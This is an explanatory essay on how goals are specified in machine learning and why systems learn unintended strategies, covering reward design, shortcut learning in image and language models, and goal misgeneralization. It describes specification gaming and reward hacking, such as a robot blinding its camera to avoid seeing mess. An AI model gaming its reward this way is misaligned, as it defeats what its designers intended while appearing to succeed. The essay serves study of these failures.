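# How goals are specified in machine learning, and why learned systems pursue unintended strategies

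## How a designer gives a learning system its goal

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data or feedback instead of rules written out by a programmer. Designers still have to convey what they want the program to do. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call this specification. They note that it is fairly easy for some tasks, such as picking out pictures that contain a traffic light, but hard for many others, because the nuances of an intention are rarely easy to express mathematically.

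When designers have no exact description of a goal, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. For example, a video company that wants satisfied viewers may measure how many minutes they watch. The system then gets better at producing the proxy. This often serves the real goal too, but sometimes it does not, and the system settles on a strategy that nobody intended.

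The intended goal is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not they have written it down. The specification is everything they supply to convey that goal: labels, scores, tests, instructions and the situations they choose for training.

### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, the designers supply labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the answers they want. Suppose a company wants its cleaning robot to predict how many minutes a room will take, so it can plan its round. The staff time two rooms and find that one of 10 square metres takes 2 minutes and one of 20 square metres takes 4.

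The designers next choose a model, a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The simplest one here has a single parameter, w, and predicts w minutes for every 10 square metres. (A large neural network has billions of parameters, but the procedure is the same.) They also choose a loss, a formula for how wrong a prediction is. Squaring the difference between the predicted and the true minutes will do. Training then looks for the w with the lowest average loss over the n examples in the sample:

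average loss on the sample = (1/n) × Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its label, and f(xᵢ; w) is the model's prediction.

Training starts with w = 1. The predictions are 1 and 2 minutes, the squared errors are 1 and 4, and the average loss is 2.5. Gradient descent computes the slope of the average loss with respect to w, which is −5 here, and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1.5 and the average loss falls to 0.625. The next step takes w to 1.75 and the loss to about 0.16. Each step halves the distance between w and 2, so the loss on the sample approaches zero.

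But the company already knew the times for those two rooms. It cares about the rooms its customers own. If D is the distribution of those rooms, with their true cleaning times, the quantity that matters is

expected loss = E[loss(f(x; w), y)], for pairs (x, y) drawn from D

Suppose 40% of customers' rooms are like the first example, 40% are like the second, and the remaining 20% measure 30 square metres and take 9 minutes because they hold more furniture. At w = 2 the model predicts 6 minutes for a large room, a squared error of 9, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, although its loss on the sample is zero. Setting w to about 2.47 would reduce the expected loss to roughly 0.95. Gradient descent on the two timed rooms moves w away from 2.47 because the loss on the sample is 0.56 there.

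Nobody can compute the expected loss, because nobody has all of D. Designers instead estimate it with a held-out set, labelled examples that they keep out of training and use only for checking. Ten held-out rooms drawn at random from customers' homes would include at least one large room about 90% of the time, which would reveal the error. But a held-out set only estimates performance on the source it came from, so if the company took its held-out rooms from the same small flats as its training rooms, the check would find no errors.

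Supervised learning uses a proxy even when every label is right. In image classification, according to Rudner and Toner, designers ask for the model that misclassifies the fewest training images, as a stand-in for one that classifies any image correctly.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can list the correct actions in advance but the results are easy to judge. For example, nobody can write down the right motor command for every position of a cleaning robot in every room, but it is easy to see afterwards whether the floor is clean. The learner, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a number after each one.

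The standard description has a few parts. The state is the current situation, for instance where the robot stands and where the dirt lies. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward arrives, which is a single number. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. Since an action can pay off much later, the agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum of the rewards to come:

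return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, one point earned at the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

Learning consists of making actions with high returns more probable. Suppose that in a dirty room the robot either sweeps or waits, and that it sweeps with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is an adjustable parameter. At θ = 0, this probability is one half. Suppose the robot sweeps and the return is 1. A basic policy-gradient method then adds to θ the product of the step size, the return, and the slope, with respect to θ, of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. Here the slope is one half, so with a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of sweeping rises from 50% to about 62%. A return of zero would have left θ unchanged, and a negative return would have made sweeping less likely.

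The reward enters this calculation only as a number, so the robot would learn just as readily if the point came from a faulty sensor. The update also reinforces every action in a successful run, including useless ones, and it takes many runs for the reinforcement of useless actions to average out.

Designers often use reward to guide learning as well as to define the task. An agent rewarded only when the whole house is clean may never succeed by chance, so they add small rewards for progress, such as a fraction of a point for approaching a stain. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two uses and describes the second as laying "bread crumbs" towards the goal. The agent receives only the total, so it cannot tell which part defines the task and which part is guidance.

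### What a reward can express

Much of the field rests on the reward hypothesis, formulated by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. It holds that every goal or purpose can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives over time, where each reward is a single number. If that is right, a designer with a clear goal can always find a reward to match.

Abel and colleagues examined the claim for Markov rewards, the usual kind, which depend only on the current step. They imagined a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learner to maximise. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each type, they proved that there is a task in some environment for which no Markov reward works. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter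 which.

Another of their examples, adapted here to a household robot, shows why. The robot passes through the hall and then the kitchen, and in each room it either vacuums or mops. The owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, and does not mind which is which. Suppose the reward in the hall is a for vacuuming and b for mopping, and the reward in the kitchen, after discounting, is c for vacuuming and d for mopping. The two acceptable plans earn a + d and b + c. The two unacceptable plans earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable plans cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner picks.

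Such cases also arise when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. Finally, they proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters to designers who write a reward before knowing where the system will run.

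How serious a limit is this? In the vacuuming example the repair is simple. If the state records what the robot did in the hall, the owner can pay one point in the kitchen for doing the other thing. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the general condition. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including uncertain ones. Four of their requirements come from classical utility theory:

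- The designer can compare any two prospects.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- A preference between two prospects survives when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.
- For any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth requirement, temporal γ-indifference, is that adding the same experience to the start of two histories only multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends on that experience. A Markov reward exists exactly when all five requirements hold. The owner's wish above violates the fifth, because the owner prefers mopping the kitchen if the hall was vacuumed but has the opposite preference if the hall was mopped, and multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot reverse a preference.

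Some ordinary goals also fail these conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal of maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit can violate the third and fourth conditions. For example, an owner might want the house as clean as possible while keeping average breakages within a limit. A goal that penalises variable results can violate the fifth condition, though a richer state again helps.

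Even so, these theorems probably don't describe the main obstacle in practice. They establish whether a suitable reward exists given an exact account of the task, which designers usually lack. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of behaviours it helps to produce. To choose rewards well, a designer must therefore already know how behaviours should rank, even in small matters. Abel and colleagues repeat an earlier remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to choose a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

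### Four kinds of specification in a language model

Specifying a goal is especially hard for language models, because no one can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Their designers therefore combine several partial specifications.

Training begins with a very large supervised task. The network reads text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the label is the token that came next. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of Italy with more quiz questions, because in its training data one quiz question usually follows another. Developers call these later stages post-training.

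Imitation usually comes first. People, or other models, write good responses to a range of instructions, and the network learns to reproduce them. This is supervised learning again. The demonstration is the label, and the loss grows as the network assigns lower probability to the demonstrator's words. Imitation works for any task a demonstrator can do and is willing to write out.

Designers can use human preferences when judging an answer is easier than demonstrating one. People pick the better of two answers, and developers commonly use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. That prediction serves as the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, reserves this method for open-ended quality, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Its developers used an existing open reward model to score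 the answers of the model in training instead of collecting new human judgements, so the trained model learned from raters' preferences only indirectly.

A designer can use automatic checks when a program can determine whether an output is correct. A script compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Training on these checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers used such checks alone for reinforcement learning because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous test of correctness, and they wanted to avoid a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. That is a good reason, but the training can then reward only what a program can check. Passing a check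 is also a proxy for the designer's goal, because code can pass its test cases without doing the job.

Written principles are the fourth kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes post-training meant to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which Anthropic wrote and published. Anthropic uses almost the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026. Anthropic does not rely on the principles alone. The system card for Opus 5 also mentions crowd workers who help improve the models by selecting preferred answers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists prompts and preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

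Developers have to turn written principles into training material before the principles can change a network's parameters. They can write demonstrations that follow the principles, or they can have a judge grade answers against them. The second method has become common with rubrics, which list the requirements for a single task. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five training runs on one model. In four of them, another model judged the answers against a rubric or an expert's answer, and in the fifth, hidden tests supplied the reward. A rubric can cover much that a script cannot check, but the reward then depends on how the judge interprets the rubric.

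Developers combine these methods differently. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a first stage with automatic checks across many kinds of task, a separate stage for software engineering, and a final stage of learning from human feedback to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a later model in the series, describes a single stage of verifiable rewards that follows training by imitation and covers code, mathematics, safety and chat. The network makes sixteen attempts at each prompt, and the training method raises the probability of attempts that score above the others in their group. By the end of training, many different graders, which may be scripts, reward models or judges that assign scores, have shaped one set of parameters. Where graders would score the same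 answer differently, the outcome depends on their relative weight and order in training, and it seems unlikely that anyone chose those with every such conflict in mind.

### Two gaps between intention and behaviour

A designer starts with an intended goal and writes a specification of it, from which the system learns its behaviour. Rudner and Toner call these three the ideal specification, the design specification and the revealed specification (what the system actually does once it is in use). Errors can arise when the designer turns the goal into a specification or when the system learns from that specification.

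*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early list of research questions, describes an imaginary office robot that is rewarded when there are no messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover a mess with something it cannot see through. In the version in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the robot knocks a towel over itself. Both robots are fictional, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose the robot gets one point for every step at which its camera shows no dirt, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Cleaning the room takes five steps without reward and then earns a point at every step, for a return of 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9), or about 5.9. Pulling down the towel takes only one step without reward, for a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9), which is 9. Because the towel gives the higher return, better training will only make the robot use it more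 reliably.

This is the first gap, in which the specification misstates what the designer intended. Behaviour that satisfies the letter of a specification but defeats its purpose is called specification gaming. The gap can also appear without anything that looks like a trick. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the first outcome is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 2.

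Labels, like rewards, can fail to match what a designer intends. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The company wanted strong candidates, but training on past hires favored candidates who resembled them. So the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", as Rudner and Toner recount, though it is unclear how much Amazon relied on it.

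Researchers can measure this gap in toy environments, where they know the intended goal exactly and can score it separately from the reward. Outside the laboratory, they seldom have such a second score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the agent a reward and scores it separately with a performance function that represents what the designers want. In one environment, the agent has to push a box aside to reach its destination. The reward covers only the destination, but the performance function also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can never get it out.

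To see the other gap, suppose the designers have learned from the towel and replace the camera with an inspector who examines the whole floor and never makes a mistake. They train the robot in fifty homes, and in all fifty the crumbs happen to lie under the dining table. The robot learns to go to the table and sweep there. The inspector correctly gives it full marks, since the floor is clean each time. Then a customer spills flour in the hall, and the robot goes to the table and sweeps there, although that part of the floor is already clean.

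Every reward in training was correct, but the robot still learned something other than what its designers wanted, because "remove the dirt" and "sweep under the table" fitted the fifty homes equally well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the system remains competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A robot that bumps into the sofa and misses half the flour also fails to meet its specification, but the term doesn't apply because the robot fails through lack of skill.

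One can usually tell the two gaps apart by asking how the training grader would score the unwanted behaviour. The camera-based reward gives full marks for using the towel, so the fault lies in the reward. The inspector would give the robot in the floury hall a zero, so the reward was sound and the fault lies in the learned rule. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because the choice of training homes is also part of the specification, and one could fairly say that the designers specified their goal badly by choosing fifty homes so alike. But the two faults need different repairs. A better dirt sensor would not help the robot that heads for the table, and training in a thousand more homes would not prevent the use of the towel, which works in all of them.

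## Why labelled examples do not settle which rule is learned

The robot that swept under the table had learned a rule that fitted all fifty training homes. Unintended rules can also fit a set of labelled examples, and in a small enough case we can count those rules.

### How many rules fit the same labels

Suppose the cleaning company wants a program that decides whether to clean a room now, using four yes/no features: whether the floor is dirty, whether someone is in the room, whether the lights are on and whether there is a carpet. These give 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. A rule assigns "clean" or "leave" to each input, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

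The staff correctly label 10 of the 16 inputs, which eliminates every rule that gets any of those 10 wrong. A rule can still give either answer for each of the other 6 inputs, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the labels. For each of those 6 inputs, 32 of the rules give "clean" and 32 give "leave", so a majority vote among them ends in a tie.

Many of the 64 rules look arbitrary, but some are sensible. Suppose the owner wants every dirty room cleaned, and the ten labelled inputs include no dirty room with a person in it. Then "clean if the floor is dirty" and "clean if the floor is dirty and nobody is there" both fit all ten labels. A robot that learned the second rule would leave the kitchen dirty whenever the family was in it.

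Each further label halves the number of rules that fit, but as features are added, the possible inputs soon become too numerous to label. With 20 binary features there are 1,048,576 inputs, and labelling a million of them would still leave 2^48,576 rules. Philosophers use the term underdetermination when the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about new cases. Rewards can also fit more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin.

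In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell pointed out that a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples can only repeat the labels it has received. To classify a new input, it needs some basis besides agreement with the examples for choosing one rule over another. Mitchell called this a bias, and researchers now usually call it inductive bias. It can come from the choice of model (a linear formula, for instance, cannot represent a curve) or from the way training searches for parameters.

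### What "no free lunch" proves

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems address whether any one of these preferences is better than the others, but people often overstate them. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the familiar version, which is that all learning algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems. In the example above, a uniform distribution makes each of the 64 rules equally likely to be the true one. Any program then gets three of the six unlabelled inputs right on average, whether it applies a sensible rule or always answers "leave".

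But if all 64 rules are equally likely, the six missing labels are random and unrelated to the ten known ones. No algorithm could learn to predict them, so the tie is unsurprising. The theorem doesn't imply that all algorithms do equally well on real problems.

Wolpert himself thinks the theorems matter for a different reason, which is that they allow comparisons between algorithms without any assumption about which problems are likely. His example is cross-validation, which chooses among algorithms by how well each predicts examples kept out of its training. Choosing the algorithm that predicts those examples worst does just as well, unless one assumes something about the problems. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) adds that the results are not limited to a uniform distribution over problems. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, as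 many distributions favour one as favour the other. He also points to "free lunch" theorems, which do establish differences between algorithms.

The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) criticizes the use of the same name for a different theorem. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalizes this other theorem, which states that for yes/no prediction, every learning algorithm fails on some distribution of examples. Neither theorem specifies which bias a designer should use, but they show that success on new inputs depends on an assumption about the world that the labels alone cannot supply.

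### Shortcuts, overfitting and wrong labels

Suppose the company now trains a network on photographs of rooms. The staff photograph dirty rooms in the evening, after a day's use, and clean rooms in the morning, so the rule "dirty if the picture is dark" fits every label. This is a shortcut, a learned rule that works on the training data and similar held-out data but relies on an unintended feature. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) describes the usual symptom as high accuracy on familiar data and failure under distribution shift, when later situations differ from those in training.

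Overfitting is a different fault, in which a network learns details peculiar to its training photographs, perhaps by memorising them, and so does badly on held-out photographs from the same source. The network that relies on darkness does well on those held-out photographs, because the dirty rooms in them were also photographed in the evening.

Wrong labels are a different problem. If the staff mistake dark carpets for dirt, the network learns their mistake, and anyone can find it by inspecting the rooms again. With the shortcut, every label is right, so a second inspection finds no errors. Testing the network on a photo of a dirty room taken in the morning can reveal the shortcut.

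Textbooks and lecturers have long illustrated the problem with the story of a military neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs. In the usual telling, the tanks had been photographed in one kind of weather and the empty scenes in another, and the network learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on whether the clue was cloud, the time of day or how the film was developed. It finds no primary source and concludes that the failure probably never happened. The likely origin is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The story is best treated as unverified, and documented cases can be used instead.

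*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a model may learn a shortcut. In a structural failure, the shortcut scores better on held-out data than the intended rule. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the picture didn't show, in which case the most accurate predictor for that data would have to use the ink. In underspecification, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, but nothing in the data favours the intended rule during training.

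### Why training often picks the easiest feature

When several features fit the labels, which ones the model relies on depends on the inductive bias of the training method. Gradient descent changes a parameter more when the loss slopes more steeply with respect to it, so early training mostly increases the model's reliance on strong, simple features. Once the loss is close to zero, the slopes are too, so the model's reliance on other features grows little.

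A small calculation shows the effect. Let the correct output be +1 for a dirty room and −1 for a clean one. In the company's photographs, a darkness signal is +3 for dirty rooms and −3 for clean ones, while a fainter signal from the dirt itself is +1 and −1. The model is

prediction = u × darkness + v × dirt

Both parameters start at zero. The slopes of the squared error are −6 for u and −2 for v, so one step of size 0.05 takes u to 0.3 and v to 0.1. The prediction for a dirty room is now 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which is correct, and training stops. Setting u to 0 and v to 1 would have fitted just as well. When a dirty room is photographed on a bright morning, the darkness signal is −3 and the prediction is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the model classes the room as clean.

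In this toy model, how easily a feature is learned depends only on the strength of its signal. In larger networks, it also depends on how complicated a function is needed to predict the label from that feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which any one of several features was enough to predict the label. In one dataset, a single cutoff on the simplest feature separated the two classes, while along each of the other features the classes alternated across five bands.

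The experimenters then randomized features and measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Randomizing the simplest feature brought the AUC down to 0.5, while randomizing all the complex ones left it at 1.0, although any one of them would have been enough to classify the examples. This held for three types of network, and adding more complex features didn't change it.

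That result is extreme, but it comes from data built to produce a clear answer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than those in common use.

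The bias toward simple functions can also help, and is one common explanation of why networks generalize at all. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) acknowledges this benefit but finds that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. If one group's examples are more complex for a network than another's, the network can perform worse on that group, even when both groups are equally represented in training.

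### The hospital as a clue to pneumonia

The best-documented structural failure involves chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

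One network, trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when it was tested on each hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The network was therefore much better at ranking patients when the two hospitals were mixed than within either hospital.

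The difference in pneumonia rates explains most of this. In the pooled images, more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital in over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

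To check whether the pneumonia network exploited this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% Mount Sinai, 0.1% NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
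| 9.9% NIH, 0.1% Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network performed about equally well on held-out patients from the training hospitals and on patients in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network scored higher on held-out patients from the training hospitals, but its scores in Indiana were lower. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. Overfitting cannot explain the result, because every score comes from patients outside the training set.

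The size of the loss is less certain, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Mount Sinai's labels were also broader, counting cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

Testing at another hospital would not expose every shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detected the tubes might do well at many hospitals and still miss the patients who need a diagnosis, because they have not been treated yet and so have no tube.

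### Sentences with the same words

In the hospital data, the shortcut helped predict the labels. A model can also learn a shortcut because too few training examples contradict it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One crude rule for this task is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This rule wrongly answers yes for the pair "the guard thanked the nurse" and "the nurse thanked the guard".

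The usual training collection, MNLI, contains 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only. A model could get those 133 right by learning another crude rule, that two sentences contradict each other whenever only the first has a negation.

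They built a test called HANS around this rule and two narrower ones, which give the wrong answer in half of its cases. All four models they tried, including the language model BERT, scored well on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On the HANS cases where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most conditions, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object.

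Crowd workers also found the test hard, averaging 76%, while linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whichever answer was correct, so they were probably not following the same rules as the models.

BERT could probably tell subject from object, because it did well on other grammar tests that require the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, equal to about 8% of the original set, the models generally did very well on HANS. BERT's score on ordinary pairs also rose, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

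The repair was incomplete, however. When the added examples left out some sentence types, BERT handled some of the missing types but scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the second sentence. It had still seen many passives where the answer was no, so the examples that removed one shortcut may have taught it another, that the answer for a passive is always no.

### Same training, different rules

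If the data leave the choice of rule open, training the same network twice could produce different rules. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the same photographs with the same procedure. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

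They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a model behaves outside its usual data. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation between copies rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the figure for ordinary photographs. Accuracy varied less under other corruptions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for changed brightness. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on corrupted ones.

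Researchers pretrained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy on held-out text, but they differed in how much they relied on a shortcut, matching pronouns to professions by gender instead of by the meaning of the sentence. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models were not reliably more or less stereotyped, so a developer who chose the most accurate one would not be controlling how much it relied on gender.

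The medical results are similar but less certain. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. For skin conditions, some of the variation between skin types could have been sampling noise.

In the pneumonia case, the shortcut raised the held-out score, so choosing the model with the best score would favour it. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models that behaved very differently had nearly the same score. Relying less on gender would have reduced accuracy little or not at all, but nothing in training favoured models that did so.

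### Do more data and larger models remove shortcuts?

Most of these networks are tiny by 2026 standards, and scale may since have solved much of the problem. More data can include the cases on which two rules disagree, and larger models also seem to make better use of rare cases. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports on work from Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions in which small models sometimes failed to learn rare tasks reliably, even after extremely long training. A larger model might therefore learn from the 261 awkward pairs in MNLI that BERT seems largely to have ignored.

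In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a larger image network that had first been trained on a far bigger collection of photographs. The larger network classified 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. But over 30 repetitions of its final training, its accuracy still varied about nine times as much on those images as on ordinary ones. Using a larger network and more data made the typical model much better, but did not fully determine which model training would produce.

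Adding data from the same source is less promising. A million more evening photographs of dirty rooms would not help a network separate dirt from darkness. Even adding a new source can introduce a shortcut, as happened when data from two hospitals with different pneumonia rates were pooled. The pooled network still had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on either hospital alone (0.756 and 0.725), so the extra data may have helped overall. With 39 cases, though, the difference could be chance.

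Newer language models also learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examined associations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. For instance, if most geography questions in the training data share one pattern, a model may use that pattern to choose its answer. The study found such associations in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and its test also detected them in the much larger Llama-4-Maverick and in GPT-4o. This counts against the claim that size alone removes shortcuts. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is only indirect evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

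Post-training can also introduce shortcuts after a model has learned from a huge and varied body of text. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* that real post-training data often contain misleading correlations from biases or from the way people assembled the data.

Settings other than size matter too. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that taking larger steps in gradient descent made image networks more robust to spurious correlations. That fits the idea that the training method helps determine which rule a network learns.

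Scale probably removes many shortcuts that give the wrong answer on some training examples. When a shortcut and the intended rule agree on every training example, scale helps only if the larger model's inductive bias happens to favour the intended rule.

### A predictive feature that people cannot see

With adversarial examples, it is less clear than in the earlier cases which feature is the wrong one. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace them to patterns in ordinary data that predict the label very well, but that people cannot understand and small changes can disrupt. They call these patterns non-robust features.

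Their evidence came from two experiments. In the first, they trained networks only on adversarial images whose labels looked wrong to a person. For example, they altered a picture of a dog to make a network classify it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". The trained networks still did well on new, unaltered photographs, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about cats. In the second, they removed the non-robust features from the training images. This made networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples but also less accurate on natural images, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

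Judged by the labels, using such a feature is not an error, since the feature predicts them on held-out photographs. It also differs from the hospital marker, which gave no information about an individual patient's lungs. A network that uses non-robust features does what its designers want if the goal is only to name the object correctly in ordinary photographs, but it has learned the wrong rule if the goal is to classify as people do or to keep working when someone tampers with the input. The labels are identical in both cases, so the designers have to decide whether using the feature is an error.

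There is also some doubt about how useful and how alien these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness. If non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn from them alone representations of images that work well beyond the one classification task. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to many adversarial images, so at least some of the patterns are not wholly beyond human perception.

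A network trained on medical images may use a feature that predicts pneumonia but that radiologists cannot see. It would be odd to reject a genuine sign of the disease for that reason, but radiologists cannot tell by looking whether the feature comes from the lungs or from the scanner. They would have to test the network on patients among whom pneumonia is not correlated with the scanner used.

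## Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent that learns the wrong goal can do more damage than an image classifier that gives wrong answers because it relies on a shortcut, since the agent may take hundreds of skilful actions towards something its designers never wanted. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even when every reward in training was correct, as with the robot that swept under the table.

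### Wrong goals and lost skills

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. In their definition, designers train an agent on a reward R and then put it in a new environment. There it still acts capably but earns little, because it appears to be optimising a different reward, R′. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *CoinRun*, express this as two conditions:

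in training: agent's policy ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R

in new environments: agent's policy ≈ best policy for R′, which differs from the best policy for R

During training, then, the agent's behaviour does not reveal which of the two rewards it is pursuing.

An agent can also get little reward in a new environment because its skills no longer work, which is a failure of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned one agent's view of the world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could do the intended task in the new setting, which they judge by whether a little further training or prompting would get it to do so. Their definition covers any learning system, including those trained without rewards.

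### The coin at the end of the level

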